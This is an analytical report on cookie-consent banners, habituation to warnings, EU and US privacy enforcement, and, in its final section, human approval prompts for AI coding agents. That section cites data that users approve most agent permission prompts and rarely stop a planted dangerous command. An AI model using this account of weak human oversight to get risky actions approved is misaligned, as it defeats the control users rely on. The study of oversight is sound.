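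| 52% | French participants comfortable with sharing data online, even without knowing exactly how it is used |
| 53% | French participants who pressed "Accept to be tracked" |
| 61–65% | American acceptances on the neutral banner |
| 83% | French acceptances on the neutral banner, with no way to close it |

Participants opened the settings to accept cookies on nearly a fifth of the banners that left "Accept" off the first screen, which would be hard to explain if only 3% of people were willing to accept them. More than half of the French participants pressed a button that said it would let the website track them, so misleading labels can't explain those clicks. Habit may account for some of these clicks, but it is a weaker explanation when accepting takes extra work.

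However, people can accept tracking for reasons other than wanting it. When Farronato and colleagues asked participants why they had accepted all cookies, 39% said they trusted the website, 22% said it was easier and 18% said they wanted the website to work well.

Jin (2026), an economist who discussed the experiment at the US Federal Trade Commission, asks whether people accept because they fear losing convenience if they refuse. There is some evidence that they do. According to Bielova and colleagues, Utz and colleagues found that 48% of users thought declining on a neutral banner would block or break the website. Someone who accepts for this reason wants a working website, and might refuse if they knew it would work either way.

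Jin also asks whether an acceptance rate of 61% to 65% is too high, given how often people express concern about privacy in surveys. Of the 917 people eligible for the American experiment, 877 agreed to take part, which is evidence against the explanation that people who dislike tracking avoid studies that record their browsing. The 2025 survey also found similar attitudes among earlier participants, other Americans and Europeans. On average, respondents rated the importance of controlling who can access information about them at 4.4 out of 5. That need not conflict with their clicks, since people can value this control and still choose to accept tracking.

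When people are asked about particular uses of data, their answers come closer to the campaigners' view. Among the Americans who accepted only some types of cookie, 83% allowed cookies for preferences and functions, but only 7% allowed advertising cookies. These people are a poor guide to everyone else, because they gave only about 3% of the answers on the neutral banner and had taken the trouble to choose. Their answers still show that a single "Accept all" button can hide large differences between the uses a person would allow and those they would refuse.

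The French survey also points to a gap between clicks and preferences, though a smaller one than campaigners suggest. Although 31% of participants said they were not comfortable sharing their data in any way, only 17% refused or customised on the neutral banner. If the survey answers are right, at least 14% of participants accepted tracking they didn't want. But the survey question was about sharing data in general, and 55% said they were comfortable accepting all cookies on shopping websites like those in the experiment.

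The experiments suggest that most people would not refuse advertising cookies on a fair banner, even though campaigners are probably right that few people value these cookies for their own sake.

### When the design favours privacy

Bright patterns can seem to solve this gap by correcting a habit that dark patterns created. In France, all three raised refusals to between 34% and 47%. Bielova and colleagues compare these results with their survey, which suggested that 31% to 48% of people would refuse or customise if their choices matched their preferences.

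However, a matching total doesn't show that the people who refused were the ones who object to tracking. Suppose 31 out of 100 visitors object, and a bright banner produces 34 refusals. Some of the 34 may not mind tracking but clicked the refuse button because it was highlighted, while some of the objectors may still have accepted out of habit. The survey's range is also wide enough to include the refusal rates of all three bright patterns, which differ by up to 13 percentage points. And participants answered the survey after seeing the banners, which may have influenced their answers.

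If designers adjust how strongly a banner steers people until its refusal rate matches a survey, the clicks provide no independent evidence of what people want, because they only reproduce the survey's findings.

Highlighting the "Decline" button doubled refusals in France, although it gave visitors no new information about cookies. As with any other visual nudge, the extra clicks should be treated cautiously as evidence of what visitors wanted. If highlighting "Accept" had doubled acceptances, few people would conclude that the additional visitors wanted tracking.

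The buttons that mention tracking are easier to defend, because they state a consequence of each choice. Under CNIL's guidelines, people should know the consequences before they consent. Participants also spent longer on the banner with these buttons (5.7 seconds, against 4.1 on the neutral one), which may mean that they thought about the decision. But the buttons mentioned a drawback of accepting and none of the benefits, such as a website that remembers the visitor's preferences. Participants who saw this banner were also less likely to think that the choices were presented with their interests in mind.

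The best evidence in favour of bright patterns is how satisfied people were with their choices afterwards. Across all the French banners, 78% of those who declined were satisfied, compared with 48% of those who accepted. Overall satisfaction rose from 54% on the neutral banner to 64% on the one that mentioned tracking, which is about what one would expect if the additional refusers were as satisfied as the others. If bright patterns had pushed many people into refusals they didn't want, overall satisfaction should have stayed flat or fallen.

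This suggests that many of the people the design influenced did prefer to refuse. But the survey had just told participants what the study was about, and some may have thought saying they were satisfied with refusing was the right answer.

As with defaults, a choice that goes against what the design encourages is better evidence of what a user wants than one that follows it. The most informative French answers therefore came from the 53% who pressed "Accept to be tracked" and the 4% who refused or customised even though refusal was on a second screen. Using the earlier method for counting consistent choosers, roughly 43% of participants would have accepted on one of these banners and refused or customised on the other.

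## Attention, repetition and understanding

The banner experiments mostly tested how people answered a single request. In ordinary life requests keep arriving, and people may think less about the hundredth than the first. Critics call this consent fatigue, a label that covers three different problems.

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a prompt they have seen many times. It happens automatically, even to someone who means to pay attention. Consent fatigue, in the strict sense, is closer to a decision. The person could read the request, but answering carefully takes effort and the requests keep coming, so they choose not to. People can also read a request and misunderstand it, even the first time they see it.

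All three can produce the same careless click, but they predict different results if a designer cuts the number of prompts.

| Problem | How researchers measure it | What should happen if prompts become rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Brain activity, eye movements, or whether people notice when a familiar prompt changes | Attention partly recovers |
| Saving effort | Whether people take less care when prompts come more often or take longer to answer | People take more care over each prompt |
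| Misunderstanding | Quizzes, or asking people to explain what a prompt allows | Little changes, because people still don't know what they are agreeing to |

Some researchers measure fatigue by asking people about it. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), for example, added a privacy fatigue questionnaire to its second banner experiment. Questionnaires can detect fatigue that people notice in themselves, but habituation is largely unconscious, so measuring it requires other methods.

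### How quickly people stop seeing a warning

Most of the direct evidence on habituation comes from security warnings, such as the box that appears before a computer installs unknown software. Much of it is around a decade old, but human attention has probably changed less since then than the warnings have. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues) used brain scans and found that activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning.

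Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), followed the effect over five days. The same 15 people spent about half an hour a day in a scanner, viewing 260 images of warnings and ordinary software. Some of the software images were new each day, so that the researchers could distinguish habituation, which should dull responses only to repeated images, from tiredness, which should dull responses to all of them. Responses to repeated warnings fell within each session and across the week. Participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points in a warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

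The same researchers then tested whether people also act differently. They built what looked like an independent app store and asked students to install three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as charging purchases to a credit card or recording audio at any time, and the students had to pass a quiz on the list before starting. The 102 students in the analysis saw fewer than five warnings a day on average.

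Students who always saw the same warning design rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. For a second group, the store kept changing the warning's appearance, sometimes with an animation, and the rejection rate fell only from 87% to 76%.

The quiz makes it unlikely that misunderstanding caused this decline. It's harder to rule out that students accepted risky apps to save effort, since rejecting one meant finding another. But changing how the warning looked didn't make rejecting an app any easier, so effort can't readily explain the gap between the groups. The change prevented about two thirds of the decline, which suggests that habituation caused most of it. Showing prompts less often may also help, since the odds that a student rejected a risky app roughly doubled after a day or more without warnings, although that estimate is imprecise.

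### Making people look

Designers can try to regain people's attention when they stop looking at a prompt. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) sent American online workers to review games on what seemed to be independent websites. One of the sites asked them to install software from Microsoft. The installation box showed the correct publisher to some participants and "Miicr0s0ft" to others.

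When participants saw an ordinary dialog box, 61% installed the suspicious version and 63% installed the genuine one, so the misspelt publisher's name made almost no difference. When they had to type the publisher's name first, 32% installed the suspicious version and 60% installed the genuine one. Typing the name made people notice the misspelling and barely reduced installs of the genuine version.

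A second experiment shows that designers who count only approvals of dangerous requests can easily mistake annoyance for attention. The box asked for permission either to store a website cookie or to open every file on the computer. With the ordinary box, 57% of people allowed the cookie and 51% allowed access to all files. When the box highlighted the permission and made people wait ten seconds, these figures fell to 24% and 19%. The groups that had to wait were small (fewer than 40 people each), but the delay seems to have discouraged people from allowing the harmless request about as much as the dangerous one.

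The third experiment tested what happens after heavy repetition. For five minutes, participants answered the same box as many times as they could. One line in the box counted their answers until it changed to an instruction to click "No". With the ordinary design, 14% followed it the first time. Printing the line in yellow on black raised this only to 15%, although it had worked surprisingly well on people who saw the installation box once. Designs that made people wait or do something with the line before they could answer raised it to between 43% and 73%, and typing worked best.

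Everyone in that experiment had seen many repetitions, so it couldn't show how much the repetition had reduced attention. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) therefore added groups who had seen fewer. With the ordinary design, heavy repetition cut the share who responded to the change to about a third. It made no difference with the two designs that forced people to interact with the changing text.

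An agent that made its user retype the amount of a payment would probably hold their attention better than one that printed the amount in red. But having to type a confirmation for every file the agent opens would be intolerable. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues expected people to find typing "quite annoying" and suggested it for cases where a mistake would be particularly severe.

### What phone users noticed and understood

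Forcing people to read a request helps only if they can understand it. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) examined whether Android users read and understood permission requests. Just before installing an app, users at the time saw a list of everything it might access, and they could either accept the whole list or give up the app.

In an online survey of 308 users, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers also watched 24 people install an app in person. Four looked at the permissions, ten knew about them but didn't look, and ten didn't know the permissions list existed. Three of those who knew about it said they used to look but had stopped. One participant had once worried about apps that requested her location, but stopped worrying because so many of them did. She had noticed the requests, but repetition had made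 them seem normal to her.

Understanding was worse than attention. Each survey respondent saw three permissions and answered questions about what they allowed an app to do. Only 8 of 302 respondents got all three right, and the average score was 21%. Even those who said they had looked at permissions averaged only 30%.

An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones. About half of the answers contained at least one correct option, so many people had a rough idea of a permission but thought it was broader or narrower than it was. Some of the labels were misleading. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many respondents thought it let the app charge their credit card as thought it let the app place calls.

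These figures describe a screen that Android has since replaced. Newer versions ask when an app needs the data, which often makes the reason clearer. But even professionals who use AI agents face a similar difficulty. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed another 115. The practitioners could often tell what an agent did by reviewing its output and changes, but were less clear about how it used data and what it did in the background.

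### Accesses that nobody saw

A permission list shown at installation also omits how often an app will use those permissions. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) lent 36 people specially modified phones for a week and recorded 27 million requests for protected resources. About 75% of these requests came from apps running with no visible sign to the user, and 60% came while the screen was off.

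Prompting users about every request would have been impractical. Even if the phones had prompted users only when an app was about to obtain a location, text messages or browsing history, or to send a text, each user would have faced about 5,100 prompts a day, or one every 17 seconds around the clock.

At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing when an app requested something sensitive, and told them what it had requested. Participants said they would have blocked 35% of these 423 requests, and 30 of the 36 said they would have blocked at least one. They had agreed to all of the apps' permissions at installation, so that agreement was poor evidence of what they wanted when each request was made.

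The 35% may overestimate how many requests people would really refuse. Saying "I would have blocked that" in an exit survey has no consequences, while a real refusal might have stopped the app from working. The figure also comes from only 36 people, using phones that are now obsolete. But the problem it points to remains. Wijesekera and colleagues argue that asking only the first time doesn't solve it, because a person may reasonably let a map app access their location while they are using it and then be surprised that it continues to do so afterwards. "Always allow" on an agent's permission prompt has the same weakness. Wijesekera and colleagues later tried to predict users' answers instead.

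### Why more banners did not change the answers

More frequent banners made no measurable difference in the American experiment, which is puzzling if repetition wears people down. *Data Sharing and Website Competition* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2024), an early draft of that study, reported that one group saw 76% more banners than the other.

Participants saw only about 22 banners each in the week of ordinary browsing, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the students in the app store experiment saw only about five warnings a day and still became much less careful. Their decline happened over three weeks, though, and Vance and colleagues didn't compare different warning frequencies. Participants in the banner experiment also closed more banners as the week went on, so the two studies conflict less than they first seem to.

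Participants may also have spent years dismissing cookie banners before the study. If so, they already paid little attention to the banners, and a week with fewer of them was too short to restore it.

A more important difference is what the researchers measured. The warning experiments put something dangerous or new in a familiar dialog box and tested whether people noticed. Cookie banners present much the same choice every time, so someone who always accepts without reading may be giving the answer they would have given after careful thought. Even severe habituation could leave their answers unchanged. Habituation does harm when the right answer changes from one prompt to the next, as it does when an agent asks permission to read a calendar and then to delete a folder. The banner result therefore offers little reassurance about agents. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat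 a run of approvals as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue.

Repetition also does not always push people towards "yes". Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported in 2019 that users of a test version accepted fewer than 3% of requests from websites to send notifications, but about 85% of requests to use the camera or microphone. A website often asks to send notifications before the visitor has read any of it, while a request for the camera usually follows a decision to start a video call. People evidently still distinguished between the two kinds of prompt, even if they read neither closely. A habit of refusing notifications may serve them well, but it could also lead them to refuse notifications from a website they rely on.

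### The price of reading everything

Saving effort is easier to defend than habituation as a reason for not reading notices, because reading them all would take so long. McDonald and Cranor's *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008) estimated that an American internet user would need about 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website they visited, once a year. The estimate combined the length of policies on popular websites, the time people took to skim policies for answers to simple questions, and data on how many websites people visit.

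Clicking on banners takes much less time than reading policies. At the speed Farronato and colleagues measured, clicking a banner on every new website would take five to six hours a year, a cost they put at about $4 a week. The estimate for policies is old, and both browsing habits and policies have changed, but it would have to be too high by a very large factor for reading everything to be sensible.

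A person who never reads privacy policies may still care about privacy. They may have judged, correctly, that reading one more policy is unlikely to change what they do. Fewer, shorter notices would help this person, but not someone who reads a notice and misunderstands it.

### Uses that no notice can list

Some critics think that notices would fail even if people had unlimited time and perfect concentration. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), the legal scholar Solove argues that too many organisations hold data about each person for anyone to manage them one by one. He adds that harm often comes from combining data. A hotel address reveals little, but together with a calendar entry and a pharmacy receipt it may reveal an illness. The person gave up each item separately, perhaps years apart and to different companies, and couldn't judge at the time what the combination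 would show. Solove sees a dilemma because having the state decide for everyone would take away choices that some people want to make.

Barocas and Nissenbaum argue in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014) that a notice short enough to read leaves out the details that matter, while one that includes them is too long and complicated to be useful. Large datasets are also valuable partly because analysts find unforeseen uses for them, which even a long notice could not list. Refusing to share information may not keep it private either. If enough people share both their shopping habits and their state of health, a company can learn how the two are related and guess the health of a customer who disclosed only their shopping.

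One reply is that people don't need to know every use of their data to have a preference. Someone may firmly want no company to infer their illnesses from their messages, even if they can't name the companies or the methods. The phone users had broad preferences like this. In 53% of the cases where they would have blocked a request, they thought the app didn't need the data for its function, and in 71% of the cases where they would have allowed one, they thought the app needed it. A person can believe for years that an app should take only what its task needs, even as apps and data practices change.

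This reply answers the complaint that there are too many uses to list, but not the problem that data can be combined. A person who wants nobody to infer their illnesses still can't tell whether to let an agent read one more email, because the risk depends on what others later do with it. The reply helps even less with guesses based on other people's data, which the person can't prevent by refusing consent. To act on a preference about outcomes, someone has to limit what companies may infer or do, and a yes or no at the moment of collection is a clumsy way to express those limits.

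The objection is also weaker for some of an agent's requests than for others. A prompt to approve a payment can state the amount and the recipient, which is most of what the user needs to know, so a careful answer can be well informed. Even a careful answer can't be as well informed when a provider asks to keep a conversation for training, because nobody can list everything that a future model might do with what it learned.

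## What the law requires of consent and what enforcement has changed

Under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, as amended in 2009, a company may store information on a user's device, or read information already there, only with the user's consent. The main exception is for storage or access strictly necessary for a service the user has expressly requested. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, sets four requirements for consent, so a click on "Accept" does not always qualify. Regulators can check each requirement by inspecting a banner, and researchers can test each one on users.

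| Requirement | What a regulator can check | What an experiment can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Freely given | Whether refusing takes more steps than accepting, and what the user loses by refusing | Time needed to refuse, and how many people expect the website to break if they do |
| Specific | Whether each purpose has its own choice | How much people's answers differ between purposes |
| Informed | Whether the screen states the purposes, the recipients and the consequences | How many people can explain what accepting allows |
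| Unambiguous | Whether the user did something active, such as pressing a button | How many people know which answer that action gives |

The definition does not require that people would give the same answer on a different layout, or that they remember their answer and stand by it later, both of which make a click good evidence of a preference. A banner that highlights "Decline" and one that doesn't may both produce valid consent, even though the highlighting doubled refusals in the French experiment.

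Regulators have rarely relied on experiments to decide whether consent was valid. *Survey of academic studies measuring the effect of dark patterns* (Bielova, 2022), written at the French regulator CNIL, found only a few decisions in the EU that used them. Bielova argues that a study needs enough participants to count as evidence, and that they should come from the regulator's own country, represent the general public, and be tested in a setting close to everyday browsing. Of the ten studies in the survey, three had between 40 and 150 participants, mostly students or the researchers' acquaintances. American studies are also weak evidence in Europe, because Americans have seen fewer banners and under different rules. Regulators' guidelines also developed largely apart from the research. Bielova and colleagues cite a comparison of 17 guidelines with 11 user studies that found 11 gaps and only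 three points of agreement.

### Pre-ticked boxes and equal buttons

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in October 2019 that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked is not consent. Planet49, a German company, had run an online lottery whose entry form had such a box. Anyone who left it ticked let the company set cookies that tracked them for advertising. The court reasoned that nobody can tell whether a person who leaves a box ticked has agreed, has not read the text or has not even noticed the box. Goldin and Reck's method treats defaults in much the same way.

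The ruling also requires websites to tell visitors how long cookies last and whether third parties can access them. It does not address whether consent is freely given when it is required to enter a lottery, because the German court had not asked about that.

Banning pre-ticked boxes did not stop websites from putting the refusal button on a second screen, so CNIL's 2020 guidelines required that refusing have "the same degree of simplicity" as accepting. The accompanying recommendation urged websites to put both options on the same screen, though a company may ignore it if it finds another way to comply. Published decisions against companies carry more weight, and Bielova and colleagues read the French decisions as requiring a way to refuse on the first screen.

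CNIL could bring these cases itself, even against companies with their European headquarters in Ireland, because it brought them under the ePrivacy rules. The GDPR's "one-stop shop", in which the regulator where a company has its European headquarters leads the case, does not apply to those rules.

### The main cases

| Announced | Company and place | Sum | What the authority faulted |
|---|---|---|---|
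| January 2022 | Google, France | €150 million | Refusing cookies on google.fr and youtube.com was harder than accepting them |
| January 2022 | Facebook, France | €60 million | Refusing cookies on facebook.com was harder than accepting them |
| March 2025 | Honda, California | $632,500 | Turning advertising cookies off took two steps and turning them on took one |
| September 2025 | Google, France | €325 million | Account sign-up steered users towards personalised advertising and hid a condition of access; Gmail showed adverts among emails without consent |
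| September 2025 | Shein, France | €150 million | The website set cookies before visitors chose and after they refused |
| September 2025 | Amazon, United States | $2.5 billion | Amazon enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made cancelling hard |
| September 2026 | Google, Ireland | €403 million | Google used location data unlawfully and unfairly under account settings |
| October 2026 | Fnac Darty, France | €7 million | The retailer's app tracked browsing without consent |

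The 2022 cases concerned obstacles to refusing cookies. DW's *France fines Google, Facebook over cookies* (2022) reported that both companies had three months to change their designs. CNIL based the fines partly on the advertising profits that cookies indirectly generated, according to Hunton's *CNIL fines big tech companies 210 million euros for cookie violations*.

California's privacy regulations similarly prohibit making the path to the more private option longer or harder than the path to the less private one. The state's privacy agency applied this rule to Honda's cookie tool, which let visitors allow all cookies with one click but made them switch off advertising cookies and then confirm.

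The Amazon settlement concerned a recurring payment rather than tracking, so it is more relevant to agents that make purchases. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had described a cancellation process of four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing, but agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, and to offer a clear button for declining Prime. Amazon can no longer label that button "No, I don't want Free Shipping", which described refusal only by what the customer would lose.

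### What changed after the fines

As a baseline from before the French campaign, a 2020 study by Nouwens and colleagues examined popular UK websites that used the five leading consent tools. Only about 13% made refusing everything as easy as accepting everything. In France, CNIL tracked the cookies that websites set before visitors made any choice, and did not repeat the 2020 count.

CNIL's *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023) reports that, among the 1,000 most popular websites in France, the share that set more than six third-party cookies fell from 24% to 12% between January 2021 and August 2022, while the share that set none rose from 20% to 29%. Over roughly the same period, CNIL checked 125 websites and services and issued 94 orders to comply, which it closed once the sites had fixed the problems. CNIL also reports that some multinational companies changed their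 designs across Europe.

This is good evidence that websites responded, but the size of the effect is uncertain. CNIL had no comparison group of websites outside its reach, and advertisers were already looking for alternatives to third-party cookies, so part of the fall may reflect a change in tracking methods. The measurements also cover only the first page load, before anyone has pressed "Refuse".

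CNIL's surveys, each of more than 1,000 people, give a rough measure of how users' answers changed. The share who said they refused cookies rose to 39% by June 2022, while 59% said they accepted them. These figures can't establish CNIL's conclusion that "consent fatigue" had not taken hold, because a tired visitor may get used to refusing everything as easily as accepting everything. People may also overstate how careful they are. In the French experiment, only 17% refused or customised cookies on a neutral banner.

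Stated willingness to accept cookies for targeted advertising also rose, from 44% in December 2019 to 52% in June 2022, which is more than chance would explain in samples of this size. People may mind tracking less when they can refuse it, or they may have got used to being tracked. Enforcement that makes refusal easier does not necessarily make people less willing to accept advertising cookies.

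Large companies have kept changing their designs since then. MLex quotes du Marais of CNIL: "there is a change in the behavior of large platforms". CNIL's *Cookies and tracking devices* records that the regulator closed its 2025 order against Google in September 2026. But by then Google had received three French fines over cookies, in 2020, 2022 and 2025, each larger than the last. Smaller companies have also lagged. Captain Compliance's *CNIL Steps Up Enforcement with 23 New Sanctions Under Simplified Procedure* reports that CNIL sanctioned ticket sellers and telemarketing companies, among others, in 2026, some for banners that took one click to accept and several to refuse.

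The total fines announced can give a misleading picture of the pressure on companies. The law firm Hogan Lovells calculated that two decisions on a single day accounted for 98% of the €486 million in fines that CNIL imposed in 2025. In Ireland, a fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it, and the Data Protection Commission (DPC) has collected about €20 million of the more than €4 billion it has imposed.

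### A refuse button can still mislead

The 2025 cases show why counting refuse buttons overstates how much control users have. Until October 2023, it was harder to refuse cookies for personalised advertising than to accept them when creating a Google account. Google then made refusing equally easy. According to CNIL's *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails* (2025), consent was still invalid because Google did not tell people that they had to accept advertising cookies, whether for personalised adverts or not, to use its services. Someone who refused personalised adverts could reasonably have thought they had refused all advertising cookies.

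Shein's banner had a "Reject all" button on the same screen as "Accept", but when visitors pressed it, the website set new cookies and kept reading old ones, according to CNIL's *Cookies placed without consent* (2025). PPC Land's *French regulator fines Shein's subsidiary €150 million for cookie violations* reports that 32 cookies stayed active. The banner also omitted the cookies' advertising purpose. In a notice about the publisher of vanityfair.fr, also titled *Cookies placed without consent*, CNIL again found cookies that appeared before visitors chose and a refuse button that did not work.

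Visitors can count the clicks a banner requires, but they cannot see whether the website follows their answer. A regulator has to inspect the website's traffic to find out. Shein's banner would look close to neutral in an experiment that measured only clicks. The answers might be good evidence of what visitors wanted, but they would have had little effect on the tracking.

Informing people about advertising cookies has proved harder than changing the buttons on consent banners. In a June 2022 poll for CNIL, after two years of guidance and fines, 68% of French respondents still said that information about the companies behind these cookies was insufficient or absent. The share who found it sufficient had risen eight points since 2019, to 32%.

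Regulators also allow some "cookie walls", which require people to accept cookies to use a service. CNIL's *Cookie regulation* (2025) explains that a cookie wall can be lawful if the site presents the alternatives even-handedly and makes the consequences clear. Accepting cookies at such a wall shows only that a person wants the service more than they mind the cookies.

### Rules that do not rest on consent

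The French retailer Fnac originally did not ask its app's users for consent to tracking. The app sent a third party an identifier for each user and the products they viewed, both to recommend other products and to train the recommendation algorithm. At the hearing in October 2026, Fnac said it had chosen not to ask in order to avoid consent fatigue, according to *La CNIL se penche sur FNAC/Darty* (2026), an account by P·U·R·R, a privacy association that attended. Fnac also argued that people who installed the app and accepted its terms had expressly requested recommendations. CNIL did not accept that the tracking was necessary for a service users had requested, as its *Cookies and mobile application* explains.

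Asking people fewer questions may still be a good idea, but only if the answers they would have given are respected. A survey by the polling company IFOP (2020) for CNIL found that 70% of French respondents considered it essential for websites to ask for consent every time, even if it took longer, while 30% would rather do without. Respondents chose between two statements, neither of which described the request as unimportant, and this may have inflated the 70%. The survey also took place before the wave of banners that followed CNIL's new rules.

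The CNIL official who presented the Fnac case suggested another way to avoid asking for consent, which is not to collect the data at all. A shop can recommend a charger to anyone looking at a phone without knowing who they are. The GDPR already requires companies to collect only the data they need for a stated purpose and bars them from freely reusing it for others, whether or not the user has consented.

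Some European rules go further and forbid certain uses of data even when the user consents. Since 2024, the EU's Digital Services Act has barred online platforms from targeting adverts using profiles based on sensitive data, such as health or political opinions, and from showing minors adverts based on profiling. The bans also cover inferences that nobody could have listed in a notice.

The Digital Omnibus, a set of changes that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would reduce how often people are asked for consent and make it easier to refuse. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes exemptions from consent for security and aggregated audience measurement, one-click refusal, and a six-month ban on asking again after a refusal. The proposal also covers preference signals from browsers. As of October 2026, the Parliament and the governments had not begun final negotiations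 on it. In 2022, 61% of French respondents accepted audience measurement, so the exemption for it would match what most of them say they want but take the choice away from the rest.

In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), the American legal scholars Richards and Hartzog propose a broader duty of loyalty. It would require companies to act in the best interests of people who trust them with their data, much as a lawyer must act for a client. A company could no longer defend a harmful design by saying the user had agreed to it. The duty would suit AI agents particularly well, because users delegate decisions to them and can't supervise each one.

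Khan and Pozen's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) criticizes a closely related proposal. They argue that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that a business funded by targeted advertising can't put its users first without giving up much of its income. A vague duty might also draw attention away from rules on competition and business models. The objection about advertising is stronger for an advertising-funded chatbot than for an agent whose users pay for it, although the same company may offer both.

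Another problem with bans and duties of loyalty is that someone other than the user has to decide what is good for the user. More than half of the French participants pressed a button marked "Accept to be tracked", so a complete ban on tracking would override the choices of many apparently willing people. A ban has fewer drawbacks where few people would knowingly agree, or where the harm depends on later inferences that they can't assess. Consent is easier to defend where people want different things and a screen can state the consequences, as with most payments.

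### Which rules reach agents

CNIL (2026) wrote the current text of its cookie recommendation mainly for websites and mobile apps, but the ePrivacy rule applies to any "terminal equipment", which includes a user's laptop. An agent that opens a file on that laptop gains access to stored information, just as a website does when it reads a cookie. If the user asked for a summary of the file, the exception for strictly necessary access would probably apply. Keeping the file to train a model is harder to justify under the exception, and the Fnac decision suggests that installing the agent would not count as requesting that use. The rule covers less of what a cloud browser does, because the websites it visits store their cookies on the provider's computer.

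The GDPR still governs any personal data the agent handles, but it does not always require consent. A company may process data to perform a contract, or for a legitimate interest that people's rights do not outweigh. If a user asks the agent to make a booking, the provider can probably rely on the contract to read the user's mailbox for that purpose. In that case, the permission prompt is a safeguard the provider has chosen to offer rather than consent in the GDPR's sense, so it need not meet the standard regulators apply to consent banners, even if it highlights "Allow".

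Payments come closest to having a legal standard for prompts. EU payment law requires customers to approve most online payments through a step tied to the amount and the recipient, with exceptions such as small sums. In the United States, the law behind the Amazon case requires sellers to get a customer's express informed consent before charging for an automatically renewing subscription. Congress passed that law in 2010, when lawmakers could assume that a person would be the one giving consent.

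For data-use settings, the choice of legal basis matters more than the design of the switch. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board accepted in an opinion that companies may sometimes rely on legitimate interest to develop AI models. They must show that the interest is lawful, that they need the data and that people's rights do not override that interest. Users then have a right to object, but the company does not need their consent, so a training switch can be on by default without breaking the rule in Planet49. The Digital Omnibus would confirm legitimate interest as a possible basis for developing and operating AI systems.

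Companies must still be honest about such settings. FTC staff warned in February 2024 that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using customers' data to train AI and discloses this only by quietly rewriting its terms. The Irish decision of September 2026 is a closer precedent for the switches themselves because it covers two Google account settings, "Web & App Activity" and "Location History". Duball, in *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry*, quotes the regulator's concern that people may not have known that Google used their location to influence them with adverts. Google described the policies as historical. They dated from 2018 to 2020, so users waited more than six years for a ruling on what the switches allowed.

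## Runtime approval prompts for agents

Permission prompts share several of the features that make people click on consent banners without reading them. They interrupt people in the middle of other tasks, their wording often leaves the consequences unclear, and they keep coming. The repetition is worse with agents. Participants in the American banner experiment saw about 22 banners in a week of ordinary browsing, while developers using Claude Code may face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

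The comparison fails in other respects. Website visitors rarely care about cookies, but an agent's user chose the task and can often judge whether an action belongs to it. The right answer also changes from one prompt to the next, which is rare with cookies. Some of the harm is immediate and visible, so a user who wrongly allows a deletion may notice the missing file within minutes, while a visitor who wrongly accepts tracking may never find out.

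All this gives people more reason to answer permission prompts carefully and more chances to learn from their mistakes. But refusing also has a bigger downside, because it can hold up work the user asked for. Only data can show whether people do answer more carefully, and most of the large-scale data comes from programming agents.

### What users of Claude Code approve

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. The rise may reflect better requests from the agent or a change in the mix of requests, rather than less careful users.

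Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program run through an interpreter such as Python, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. The second kind of rule is nearly as permissive as the first, because a Python program can also delete files. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips prompts.

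Manual approval was still the default at the time, so these users probably wanted fewer interruptions. That doesn't mean they wanted every command that then ran. A developer who is tired of approving Python tests may allow all Python programs without considering that one might delete files.

### A planted command

An approval rate can't show whether people would stop a dangerous command, so Anthropic tested this directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

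Of the 1,053 testers, 143 stopped the command, or 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. (Automated review blocked 89% of the same commands.)

Habituation during the session may explain the decline but only a small part of the overall result, because about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early. If everyone had stayed that alert, 17% would have withheld approval instead of 13.6%. The testers may have brought a habit of approving from their other work, failed to understand the command, or seen no reason to care. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor decided when the planted prompt would appear. If the people who reached 50 prompts were mostly fast clickers, part of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than habituation.

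A more serious weakness is that the testers had nothing at stake. They worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own projects in it. In the survey of software practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester could therefore have recognised the danger and still approved the command. Developers might protect their own work better than the 13.6% figure suggests.

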